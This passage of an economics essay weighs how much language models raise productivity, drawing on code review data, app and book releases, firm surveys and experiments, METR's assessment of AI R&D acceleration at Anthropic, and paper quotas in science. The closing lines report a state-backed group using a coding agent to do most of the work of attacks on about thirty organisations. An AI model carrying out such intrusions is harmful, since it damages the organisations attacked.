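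Pull requests still aren't final output, and at this company they overloaded the people who had to review them. Pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by having people review less. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. Reviewers still approved about half of all pull requests without comment, but with more pull requests each, the typical reviewer gave about twice as many such approvals.

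Much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary. The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet, or code that will be hard to change in three years. The researchers could not measure what the extra code was worth to customers. They regard the company as close to a best case because it was keen on AI and had generous budgets and many new projects.

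### Apps and books that few people use

Even finished software needs users. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose sharply in several online stores after AI agents became widely available. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google Play, the number of new apps had been falling for years but recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

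Total use of new apps did not rise as a result. The researchers added up the downloads or user ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months. These totals were about the same in 2025 as in 2024 on Apple's and Google's phone stores, and they continued an earlier decline on Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

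Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps brought consumers little benefit. That seems right for the average new app, but they can't tell whether the apps were bad or good ones went unnoticed. People have limited time for apps, and only a few apps can appear at the top of a store's search results. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use. For example, an office manager may save hours every week by having an agent write a small program for scheduling shifts.

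Book releases have also surged, with somewhat better results. Amazon's monthly e-book releases rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) measured the quality of new books by how many readers rated them, adjusted for time on sale. Average quality fell, and the 100 most popular new books in each category and month were no better than before, but the next thousand improved.

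More books can improve the choice available even when the average book gets worse. If a publisher who used to receive 1,000 manuscripts now receives 3,000, most of the extra ones may be poor, but the 200th-best may still be better than before. The best-selling books already came from talented authors with loyal readers, which may be why the additional books did not affect them.

Reimers and Waldfogel revised their paper using software that detects AI-written text, and found that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained some. They estimate that these books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by 7% in 2025. Most of the difference in quality between AI books and others came from who wrote them rather than from the use of AI. A 7% gain matters, but it is small compared with a near-tripling of output. It is also well below the 25% to 50% that they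 considered possible in the long run in the first version of the paper.

### Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used the same logic to estimate AI's effect on the US economy. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each task. This relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's share of spending. Total productivity is output compared with all inputs, including machines and buildings as well as labour.

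About 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, were exposed to AI. Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks (0.20 × 0.23). He estimated that this would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%. Labour accounts for a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

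Several of these inputs are out of date. The 27% is the average from two early trials, one on writing and one on customer support, that used models from 2023 or earlier. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, so it is weak evidence of the cost of using a language model to draft a contract. The list of exposed tasks also predates agents. If firms could profitably automate every exposed task and save half of the labour cost, the same multiplication would give a gain of about 5% over ten years. That would be substantial, but far smaller than the fivefold and tenfold speedups that people report on single tasks.

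Hulten's theorem, on which the method relies, is accurate only for small changes. When savings are large and bottlenecks are severe, the true gain is smaller than the method estimates, because the extra output has to wait for tasks that haven't improved. The estimate also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could make the gain larger. Acemoglu's 0.66% is best read as an estimate of what the tools of 2023 would have achieved if they had never improved much. His method remains useful even as that figure dates, and anyone who expects a much larger gain should be able to say which input is too low.

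### Getting past the bottleneck

AI could take over code review from humans. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI tools were reviewing 84% of pull requests within a year. If the tools became as reliable as good human reviewers, the bottleneck would disappear, or at least move to the next stage.

So far, AI review seems to help without solving the problem. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people, and 77.8% said the number of pull requests needing review had grown since AI-written ones became common. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, and 14% more comments on each, after their projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. People at first submitted more changes when they knew a quick automatic review was available, and bots submitted more and larger changes.

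Most developers still use AI to assist with code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% used it to understand a pull request or guide their review, but no more than 23% let it write review comments autonomously. The study also found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the volume problem, but this evidence is correlational, and overloaded teams may be the most likely to turn to AI. All three studies describe tools and habits that are changing quickly.

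People can also move to the bottleneck. The weak-link formula above holds human effort fixed while machine work grows, which is unrealistic over more than a few weeks. Suppose a programmer spends half the day writing code and half reviewing it. If a model writes unlimited code and the programmer still reviews for only half the day, output rises to 1.26 times its old level. If the programmer reviews all day, it rises to 2.52 times. This assumes that the eighth hour of review is as careful as the first, which is doubtful. Still, a firm that moves its staff to the bottleneck will gain far more from the same tool than one that doesn't.

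Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, build this into Kremer's model by giving a worker a fixed amount of time to divide among tasks, with output depending on the product of the tasks' qualities. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. A lawyer who no longer reads through routine documents can put more care into strategy. Automating one task also changes the value of automating the next, so a firm may gain little from each tool alone but a good deal from several together. They conclude that forecasts that add up the tasks a machine can do will overstate how many workers it displaces.

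*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps and shows that the gains depend on whether the steps suited to AI are next to one another. Suppose a process has six steps that take a person ten minutes each, AI can do three of them almost instantly, and each check of its work takes six minutes. If the three steps are scattered, the person has to check three times, and the process takes 48 minutes instead of 60. If they are adjacent and the person can check only the final result, it takes 36. Rearranging the work to put those steps together here doubles the time saved with the same model. The paper also finds that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones.

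As with electricity, much of the gain may have to wait for this kind of redesign. Few checks between steps may also explain why agents can now rewrite some whole programs in days or months. The old program shows what the new one should do, so people don't have to approve every step. Most office work has no such reference, and redesigning it means changing people's jobs. Deciding how to change them takes longer than installing software. In Gans's example, a hospital that starts using AI to read scans has to decide whether one person should both talk to other doctors and monitor the model, or whether those should become separate jobs.

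### If no human step remains

All the limits in this section exist because people still do part of the work, and they would disappear if machines did all of it. The time-share formula shows how abruptly this could happen. Automating half of a job makes it at most twice as fast, automating 90% makes it at most ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it at most a hundred times as fast. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the last small share of the work, so we would expect a long period of modest results before a very large one. This is the strongest reason not to treat today's 30% rise in releases as a forecast, and it is why Mechanize's founders base their case on machines that replace workers entirely.

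Jones accepts this logic but expects the end to be far off, because growth would speed up greatly only once machines had taken over the vast majority of the weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) studied past American growth to see how fast automation usually proceeds. It found that machines' productivity on individual tasks had grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, so the economy gains mainly by moving tasks from people to machines. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) summarises the results as implying that output might be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100.

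Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones and Tonetti's reasoning but disagrees about the timing. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than they allow for.

Language models are improving so quickly that the past rate of automation may be a poor guide to the future, and in software the bottleneck has already begun to move. But even in programming, where models are strongest, people still approved most of the changes at a company that was trying hard to speed up. Many jobs also include steps that a language model can't do, such as examining a patient or calming an angry customer in person. Near-complete automation seems plausible within a few years for some work that is done entirely on a computer and is easy to check. For most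 other jobs, the limits of partial automation will probably still apply over the period in which people who refuse the models are predicted to fall behind.

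## Do adopters gain a decisive lead over rivals?

A firm that refuses language models loses its place in the market only if rivals can use them to offer something much cheaper or better. The effect on cost is the easier one to work out. Suppose labour makes up 60% of what a firm spends on each unit it produces, and a free tool raises the productivity of its whole staff by a fraction *g*. The firm then needs only 1/(1 + *g*) as much labour per unit, so labour's part of the cost falls from 0.6 to 0.6/(1 + *g*), and

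fall in unit cost = 0.6*g*/(1 + *g*)

How much this hurts a rival depends on the rival's profit margin. Supermarkets often keep 1% to 3% of sales as profit, while large software companies may keep more than 20%. Two firms with margins in between might each charge 100 for something that costs 92 to make. One adopts the tool and passes its whole saving on to customers, and the other refuses the tool but has to match the new price.

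| Productivity gain across the firm | Fall in the adopter's unit cost | Profit left to the firm that refuses (was 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.2 |
| 15% | 7.8% | 0.8 |
| 100% | 30% | −19.6 |

A productivity gain of 1.4% among adopters would only slightly hurt a firm that refused to adopt. A gain of about 17% would wipe out that firm's profit, and a doubling of productivity would put it out of business within months. For firms like these, a gain therefore becomes decisive somewhere in the high teens.

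That threshold applies to the productivity of the whole firm, which is much harder to raise than productivity on one task. If a third of the staff became 15% more productive and the rest did not change, unit cost would fall by only 2.6%. The threshold also varies by trade. Labour may be only 12% of a supermarket's costs, because most of its money goes on stock. But with a margin of 2%, it would still lose three-quarters of its profit to a rival whose staff were 15% more productive. A language model seems unlikely to produce a gain that large, because most supermarket staff fill shelves and serve customers.

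### What protects firms that do not adopt

Few firms have to match a rival's price in full. A client who has used the same accountant for ten years probably won't leave to save 3%, because a new accountant would have to learn the client's affairs. A well-known brand can charge more than its competitors. Licensing rules limit who may practise law or medicine, and a local water company may have no competitor at all. The adopter may also keep the saving as profit. Its rivals then lose nothing at first, though the adopter can spend the extra money on advertising or research.

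The adopter's lead may not last either, since rivals can buy the same models from the same companies. In the government's 2025 survey, only 5% of British businesses planned to start using AI, but the share using it doubled to 32% over the next year, according to Technopolis, one of the two firms that carried out the survey. If both samples were representative, at least one business in ten started using AI within a year of having no plans to do so. Firms can adopt AI with so little planning that early adopters are unlikely to stay ahead for long unless they have also changed how they work.

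When rivals copy an early adopter, it loses its advantage, but a firm that still refuses to adopt is worse off. If only one rival has lower costs, it can keep the savings as profit. Once most rivals have lower costs, they compete the price down, and the firm that refuses has to sell at that price with its old costs. A firm may therefore lose little by adopting late but a great deal by never adopting, though only if the productivity gain is large.

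### What firms report

Executives have so far reported gains far below the threshold. Yotzov and colleagues worked with central banks to survey senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%, which would cut unit cost by 1.3% if labour makes up 60% of costs.

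A few firms could be pulling ahead of their rivals even if the average gain is small. If one firm in ten gained 14% and the others gained nothing, the average would still be 1.4%, and that firm's competitors would have reason to worry. The survey also measures productivity as sales per employee, which could miss part of a real gain. If every firm in an industry produced 10% more per worker and cut prices by a similar amount, sales per employee would hardly change. The executives also made their predictions before the models of 2026 came out. Still, they see their own firms' accounts, and most had seen no effect there. They used AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

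For the British government's second survey, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. Ingham reports that adoption had reached 45% in real estate, the sector with the second-highest rate. But about two-thirds of all British businesses were still not using AI more than three years after the release of ChatGPT. If AI had already given its users a decisive advantage, many of the businesses without it should be in trouble by now. One round of interviews can't show whether they are, because researchers would need to follow the same firms and their customers over time.

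Firms may also use AI too lightly to gain much of an advantage. A June 2026 survey by the Office for National Statistics found that the average number of AI technologies per business had not changed much since 2023. Only 15% of businesses with ten or more employees said that more than half of their staff used AI in their daily work. The share of businesses using any AI has almost tripled since 2023, The Next Web reports from the same data, but only 4% of those users said it had reduced their headcount. A firm can use a productivity gain to grow instead of cutting staff, so the 4% does not measure productivity. But if savings near the threshold were common, more firms would probably have used some of them to cut their wage bills.

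### Better firms adopt first

Yotzov and colleagues found that larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI. Any simple comparison of adopters with other firms will therefore overstate AI's effect on productivity. If adopters were already 10% more productive than other firms, and AI then added 2%, a later comparison would show a gap of about 12%, most of which would have existed without AI.

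In October 2026, Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce, published Colajanni's *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*. The study tried to account for permanent differences between countries, such as one being richer than another. Colajanni used fixed-effects regressions on data from 2021 to 2025, which remove such differences by looking at changes over time. She found that labour productivity rose with AI adoption and the relationship was statistically significant.

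The method can't remove differences between businesses if those differences change over time. For example, whatever makes a business grow fast may both raise its productivity and give it the money to buy new software. The study is also weak evidence about language models in particular, because the technologies most strongly linked to higher productivity were image recognition and process automation.

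American start-ups offer a sharper comparison, because ChatGPT's release took most of them by surprise. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, compared start-ups whose staff did many tasks that generative AI could help with to those whose staff did few. The more exposed start-ups cut jobs within two quarters of the release, mostly in junior and implementation roles. They also became more productive, scaled up faster and moved through funding rounds more quickly.

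This is closer to what a decisive advantage would look like, but the timing weakens the evidence. ChatGPT came out while interest rates were rising and technology companies were laying off staff. Start-ups with many programmers were highly exposed to both AI and that downturn. The downturn could explain some of the job cuts, though it does less to explain the faster funding. New firms also made up for the jobs lost at existing ones, so start-ups may have faced more competitors as well as lower costs.

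### Experiments with firms

Randomized controlled trials avoid the problem of better firms adopting first. Few trials have randomly assigned whole firms, and those few have produced very different results.

In *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied a large cross-border online retailer. They added generative AI to seven customer-facing parts of its business and randomly chose which users or products would get the new version. The experiments involved millions of users and products. Sales rose by as much as 16.3% in one part and did not clearly rise in three. Prices and other inputs stayed the same, so the extra sales were a real gain for the retailer. This is impressive for tools from 2023 and 2024, but the 16.3% applies only to sales through one part of the business. The experiments also do not show whether the customers would otherwise have bought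 from a competitor.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the Kenyan experiment with an AI business adviser built on GPT-4, is a more direct test because it randomized access to the tool itself. On average, firms with the adviser did not clearly pull ahead of firms without it, although some firms that had it pulled ahead of others that also did. The result may not carry over to newer tools or bigger firms, because GPT-4 is now a very old model and small Kenyan businesses have different problems from large companies.

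The largest effect comes from an experiment in which every firm had AI. *Mapping AI into Production* studied 515 start-ups from around the world in a three-month training programme run by the business school INSEAD. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all of them received AI credits, access to leading models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also learned how other firms had reorganised their production around AI. These firms found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment but as much labour as the other firms.

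Nearly doubling revenue means less in this sample than it would in an established business, because many of the firms were tiny. About a third had any revenue when the experiment began, according to Buteau, and the gains were largest among the top tenth. A few successes can therefore raise the average a lot. If nine start-ups each earned $10,000 and a tenth earned $100,000, growth to $271,000 at the largest alone would raise average revenue to 1.9 times its original level. The effect is real, because chance decided who got the training, but a typical firm should not expect to double its revenue.

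The experiment shows that firms with the same models can get very different results depending on whether they know where to use them. That knowledge could give some adopters an advantage that rivals can't simply buy. But the researchers taught it in a three-month programme, so rivals could presumably learn it too. They would find it harder to win over the customers that the better-trained firms gained in the meantime.

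### AI laboratories

The companies that build language models are the most likely to gain a lead that compounds. They can use each model to help build a better one, whereas an accountant who uses a model gets through more accounts without improving the model. They can also use a new model before anyone else can buy it, while competing law firms usually get it on the same day.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

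The public evidence is mainly a score called AECI, which combines many benchmarks. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. An unusually slow period for Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

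METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thought that other factors had mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest of these. Staff also said that they now try many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to program. In informal polls, they estimated that their own work was about 12 times faster. Much of that speedup evidently does not reach the finished model. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days may still wait weeks for a training run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the company's eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

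Even a doubling is enormous for an ordinary firm. A competitor that stayed at the old pace would fall behind by a year's worth of progress every year, or by about four months' worth if the true speedup were 1.3 times. A laboratory that refused to use its own models could not keep up for long, so adoption in this industry is nearly inevitable.

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, which does not show whether one laboratory can pull ahead of the others, since competitors use models too. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4 times, which may mean that the others have sped up less. But METR also considered that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. In November, the top two models on Epoch's index of general ability came from different companies, Anthropic and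 OpenAI, which would be unexpected if either had already gained a decisive lead. One of them could still have such a lead in models it has not released.

A lead can stay small even if it helps a laboratory make further gains. Suppose a laboratory is one month ahead, and its better model lets it gain another half month by the next generation. If each gain produces another half as large, the lead approaches a limit of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 months. If each month gained produced more than a month at the next step, the lead would grow without limit. In July 2026 two researchers at METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discussed a new economic model of a related problem, whether AI's contribution to AI research could become strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself. Nobody has published good enough data to settle that question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential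 RSI in 2027*, sees no clear bottleneck and thinks that full self-improvement, with AI building better AI, may be less than a year off. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR had sole control of its conclusions and took no payment, so the doubling deserves more weight than a company's own announcement,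 but readers have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic's stated reason for the removals was that the information could speed up other developers. If that is right, at least part of its lead is knowledge that competitors could use, and such knowledge tends to leak when staff change jobs.

### National productivity figures

If many firms had made gains near the threshold, those gains should show up in national statistics. American output per hour outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average of 2.0% a year between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2025, which The Productivity Institute calculated from the bureau's earlier data.

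Some headlines gave a higher number, such as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), which reports one quarter's growth converted to an annual rate. Quarterly rates vary too much to show AI's effect. The rate for the same quarter of 2025 was 4.9%, yet growth over that whole year was 1.9%. In manufacturing, the rate for the latest quarter was 0.3%.

About 41% of American workers were using generative AI at work by late 2025. If each of them had become 15% more productive in everything they did, national productivity would be roughly 6% higher than without AI. Spread over the years since ChatGPT's release, that would have added more than one and a half percentage points a year and nearly doubled productivity growth, but growth did not rise that much. Smaller gains could still be in the figures, since growth has averaged 2% a year since 2019, compared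 with about 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. But other things changed after the pandemic too, and the 2% average includes three years in which hardly anyone had used a language model.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at some 7,000 workplaces, in eleven occupations that chatbots should affect, including software development, accounting and teaching. They linked the answers to records of what employers paid, and compared the earnings and hours of chatbot users and non-users before and after the tools arrived. They found no effect on either earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than about 2%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

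If labour makes up 60% of costs, saving 3% of working time would cut unit cost by 1.8%, provided the employer could use all the time saved. Pay is an imperfect measure of productivity, since an employer may keep the whole gain without raising wages. The data also end in 2024, before most office workers had heard of agents. They are good evidence that early chatbots did not transform these occupations, but much weaker evidence about the tools people use now.

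### Late gains or small ones

Optimists reply that the gains will come later. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up about eight years later. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why such a delay might occur with any general-purpose technology. Firms first spend time and money on training, new procedures and reorganised jobs. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work but not most of what it creates, so measured productivity stagnates or even falls. It rises later, when the investment raises output. The economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph.

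The alternative is that the gains are small and will stay fairly small, as Acemoglu's estimate and the weak-link model suggest. National figures can't yet separate the two explanations, because under either one little would have happened by 2026. Evidence from inside firms somewhat favours the explanation that the gains are delayed. The start-ups that learned how to reorganise did much better than those that only had the tools, and at the software company that ordered its engineers to double their output, output kept rising as developers used AI more. Neither result would be likely if firms had already got most of the gains the models can offer. But a start-up has little to reorganise, and a large bank may find that the changes cost more than they bring in.

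The claim that AI's productivity gains are merely delayed can be tested only if it says when they will arrive. The American executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected a gain of 2.25% over three years, or about 0.75% a year. If AI had been adding almost nothing before, this would raise national productivity growth from roughly 2% to 2.75% a year until the end of 2028. Economists would notice that increase, which is more than ten times the rate Acemoglu estimated. But the full 2.25% gain would cut a typical firm's costs by only 1.3%, far too little to ruin a competitor that had refused to adopt AI.

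If the gains from language models came from the model alone, a firm could wait until its rivals began to pull ahead and then subscribe. But if the gains come from years of reorganisation, a firm that waits for proof may start that work several years behind its rivals. This is a sensible reason to experiment early, especially in software, where rivals' gains are already easier to see. The reason is much weaker for a firm whose staff spend most of the day on work that no language model can do.

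## Can competition force adoption where total output barely grows?

People can feel forced to adopt a tool that adds nothing to total output if it helps one of them beat another. Suppose two equally good applicants compete for a prize worth 100, such as a research grant. Using a language model takes money and effort worth 10. If both applicants use one, or neither does, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one does, that applicant has a 70% chance. An applicant's expected payoff is their chance of winning times 100, minus 10 if they use the model.

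| Applicant's expected payoff | Rival does not adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant does not adopt | 50 | 30 |
| Applicant adopts | 60 | 40 |

Each applicant is 10 better off adopting than not, whatever the other does, so both adopt and each ends up with 40 instead of 50. Together they have spent 20, but the grant is no bigger and their chances of winning it are unchanged. If either stopped alone, that applicant's payoff would fall from 40 to 30.

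In this example, adoption pays if it raises the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, since each point is worth 1 and the model costs 10. If the model cost only 1, any gain above 1 point would be enough. A cheap tool can therefore spread through a contest even if it gives only a very small advantage, far below the productivity gain in the high teens that would ruin a typical firm's competitors.

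Few real contests are purely competitive. An applicant might use the model to plan better research, and then the public would gain even if the applicants did not. Science is a useful case because a paper can add to knowledge while also helping its author compete for jobs, grants and readers. The supply of these does not grow just because scientists write more papers.

### More papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three large archives, dated January 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, and used the differences in wording to detect later abstracts that a model had probably helped to write. They counted a scientist as an adopter from the first such abstract and compared adopters with similar scientists who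 had none. Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences).

The gains were larger for scientists who probably wrote English as a second language. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions gained 43% to 89%, while those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained 24% to 46%. If these estimates are right, the models partly removed an unfair handicap, but native speakers who refused to use them would also have lost some of their lead.

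Among papers with no sign of language-model use, those in more complex prose were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers written with a model's help, they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Editors can therefore no longer treat sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work, though these results don't establish that papers written with a model were worse on average.

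The estimated rise in output is much less secure. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) points out that scientists whose papers have not yet been flagged have probably had some slow months, because each extra paper is another chance to be flagged. Their output after the first flag therefore looks high by comparison, even if the model made no difference. If a detector flags one paper in five at random, then under the comment's simplest assumptions, output in the month before the first flag would be 20% below normal, and a return to normal would look like a 25% increase.

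They found the same problem in the real data. Their replication produced a rise of about 43% after adoption, but when they flagged papers for containing ordinary words such as "data" or "find", the apparent rise was about 45%. Kusumegi and colleagues had warned that their design could not establish cause. Language models may still have raised output by mid-2024, but this method can't show it.

Contaldi (2026) counted arXiv submissions instead of using detectors. Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, close to the archive's historical rate, so chatbots had no visible effect. From December 2025 to September 2026, after companies released models that could work on their own for long periods, submissions were 17% above that trend. Mathematics submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026.

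The increase was largest in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk. In theoretical particle physics, annual growth rose from 4% to 22%, while in experimental particle physics it fell from 14% to 11%. In mathematics, the number of single-author papers increased by 70%. Agents are the most plausible explanation, though something else could have changed in the theoretical fields at the same time. Contaldi had an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 do the analysis and write the first draft of his own paper in under four hours. He estimates that this would otherwise have taken him at least a week.

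Some of the new mathematics is probably valuable, since models have solved famous problems, but we can't tell from submission counts how much of it is. In other fields, there are signs that usable research has grown less than submissions. Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, according to research that Lawford (2026) cites in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*. Manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text accounted for most of the increase, and editors were much more likely to reject them without review.

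*The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that submissions to the publisher Springer Nature grew by more than 30% in 2025, to 3.1 million. Reviewers' time has not grown to match. The organisers of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, write that many established researchers "feel pressure to use these tools" because jobs have become more competitive. We would expect this pressure in a positional contest, but the organisers are reporting an impression, not a measurement.

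### Rules that bind everyone

If the funder in the example banned language models and enforced the ban, both applicants would get 50 again and be better off than when they were free to choose. To deter cheating, the expected penalty would have to exceed the 10 that a cheat gains. With a penalty of 50, the funder would need to catch more than one cheat in five.

A promise between the applicants would not be enough, because each could gain 10 by breaking it. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) models a similar problem among scientists. Voluntary restraint achieved almost none of the possible improvement in accepted papers when the scientists gave little weight to the quality of science as a whole, but more than 80% of it when they cared mostly about that quality. Competitors could therefore restrain themselves without a rule in principle, but they would have to be unusually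 public-spirited.

Conference organisers and archives have mostly restricted the number of papers rather than the use of models. They can easily count papers but can't reliably detect a model's help. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. From 1 October it limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what authors should be allowed to do.

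Gault (2026) reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a relatively small proportion of authors who submit many low-quality papers and take up the volunteer moderators' time. Contaldi's data suggest that stopping them won't reduce the total much. In mathematics, two-thirds of the growth came from an increase in the number of authors, and fewer than a quarter of the papers in September 2026 had an author with three or more that month. In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap did not stop the growth, though the number might have been higher without it.

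STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, chose stricter rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is because AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. Authors must use their own names and may appear on at most five submissions each, and the organisers make every submission public. Both authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose it.

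Each submission also needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. This is a clever rule because the video takes little effort for someone who understands the proof but a great deal for someone who does not, so the extra work falls mainly on the entrants the organisers want to discourage.

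The public list still showed 1,665 submissions to STOC in early November, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600. The final number may be lower, because papers without a video by 16 November counted as withdrawn.

ICLR's limits are looser. An author may appear on up to 20 papers, but fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number the year before. Authors may also submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. The organisers admit that this rule could tempt newcomers to add an experienced researcher as a co-author who did none of the work. Submissions still tripled to about 60,000, according to STOC's figures.

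None of these rules removes the reason to use a language model. Lawford's theoretical analysis of quotas shows why. Suppose an author has *M* manuscripts whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and may submit only the best *K* of them. The expected average quality of the submitted papers is

Q = 1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1))

If each author may submit only two papers, an author with four manuscripts submits the best two, which have an average quality of 0.70. If a model helps the author write ten, the average of the best two rises to 0.86. The author with the model still has an advantage, but now readers benefit too, because the author competes by choosing better papers instead of submitting more.

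This depends on the extra manuscripts being as good as the old ones and on authors knowing which of their manuscripts are best. Authors are poor judges of their chances of acceptance. At one computer science conference, the median author estimated a 70% chance when the true rate was about 25%. But authors seem much better at ranking their own papers. At another conference, their rankings predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

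A rule can therefore end a race for volume without ending adoption. Ending adoption too would require a ban that organisers could enforce, as they can at a chess tournament by searching the players. Such a ban would also deprive scientists of help that many find useful regardless of what their rivals do.

### Attackers and rival states

Nobody can impose such a rule on computer criminals. If they use a language model to find flaws in a bank's software, and the bank buys one merely to keep up, its customers are no better off than before. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations, and that the agent had done 80% to 90% of the work. The attack on the HAWK signature scheme shows that a model can also find new weaknesses.

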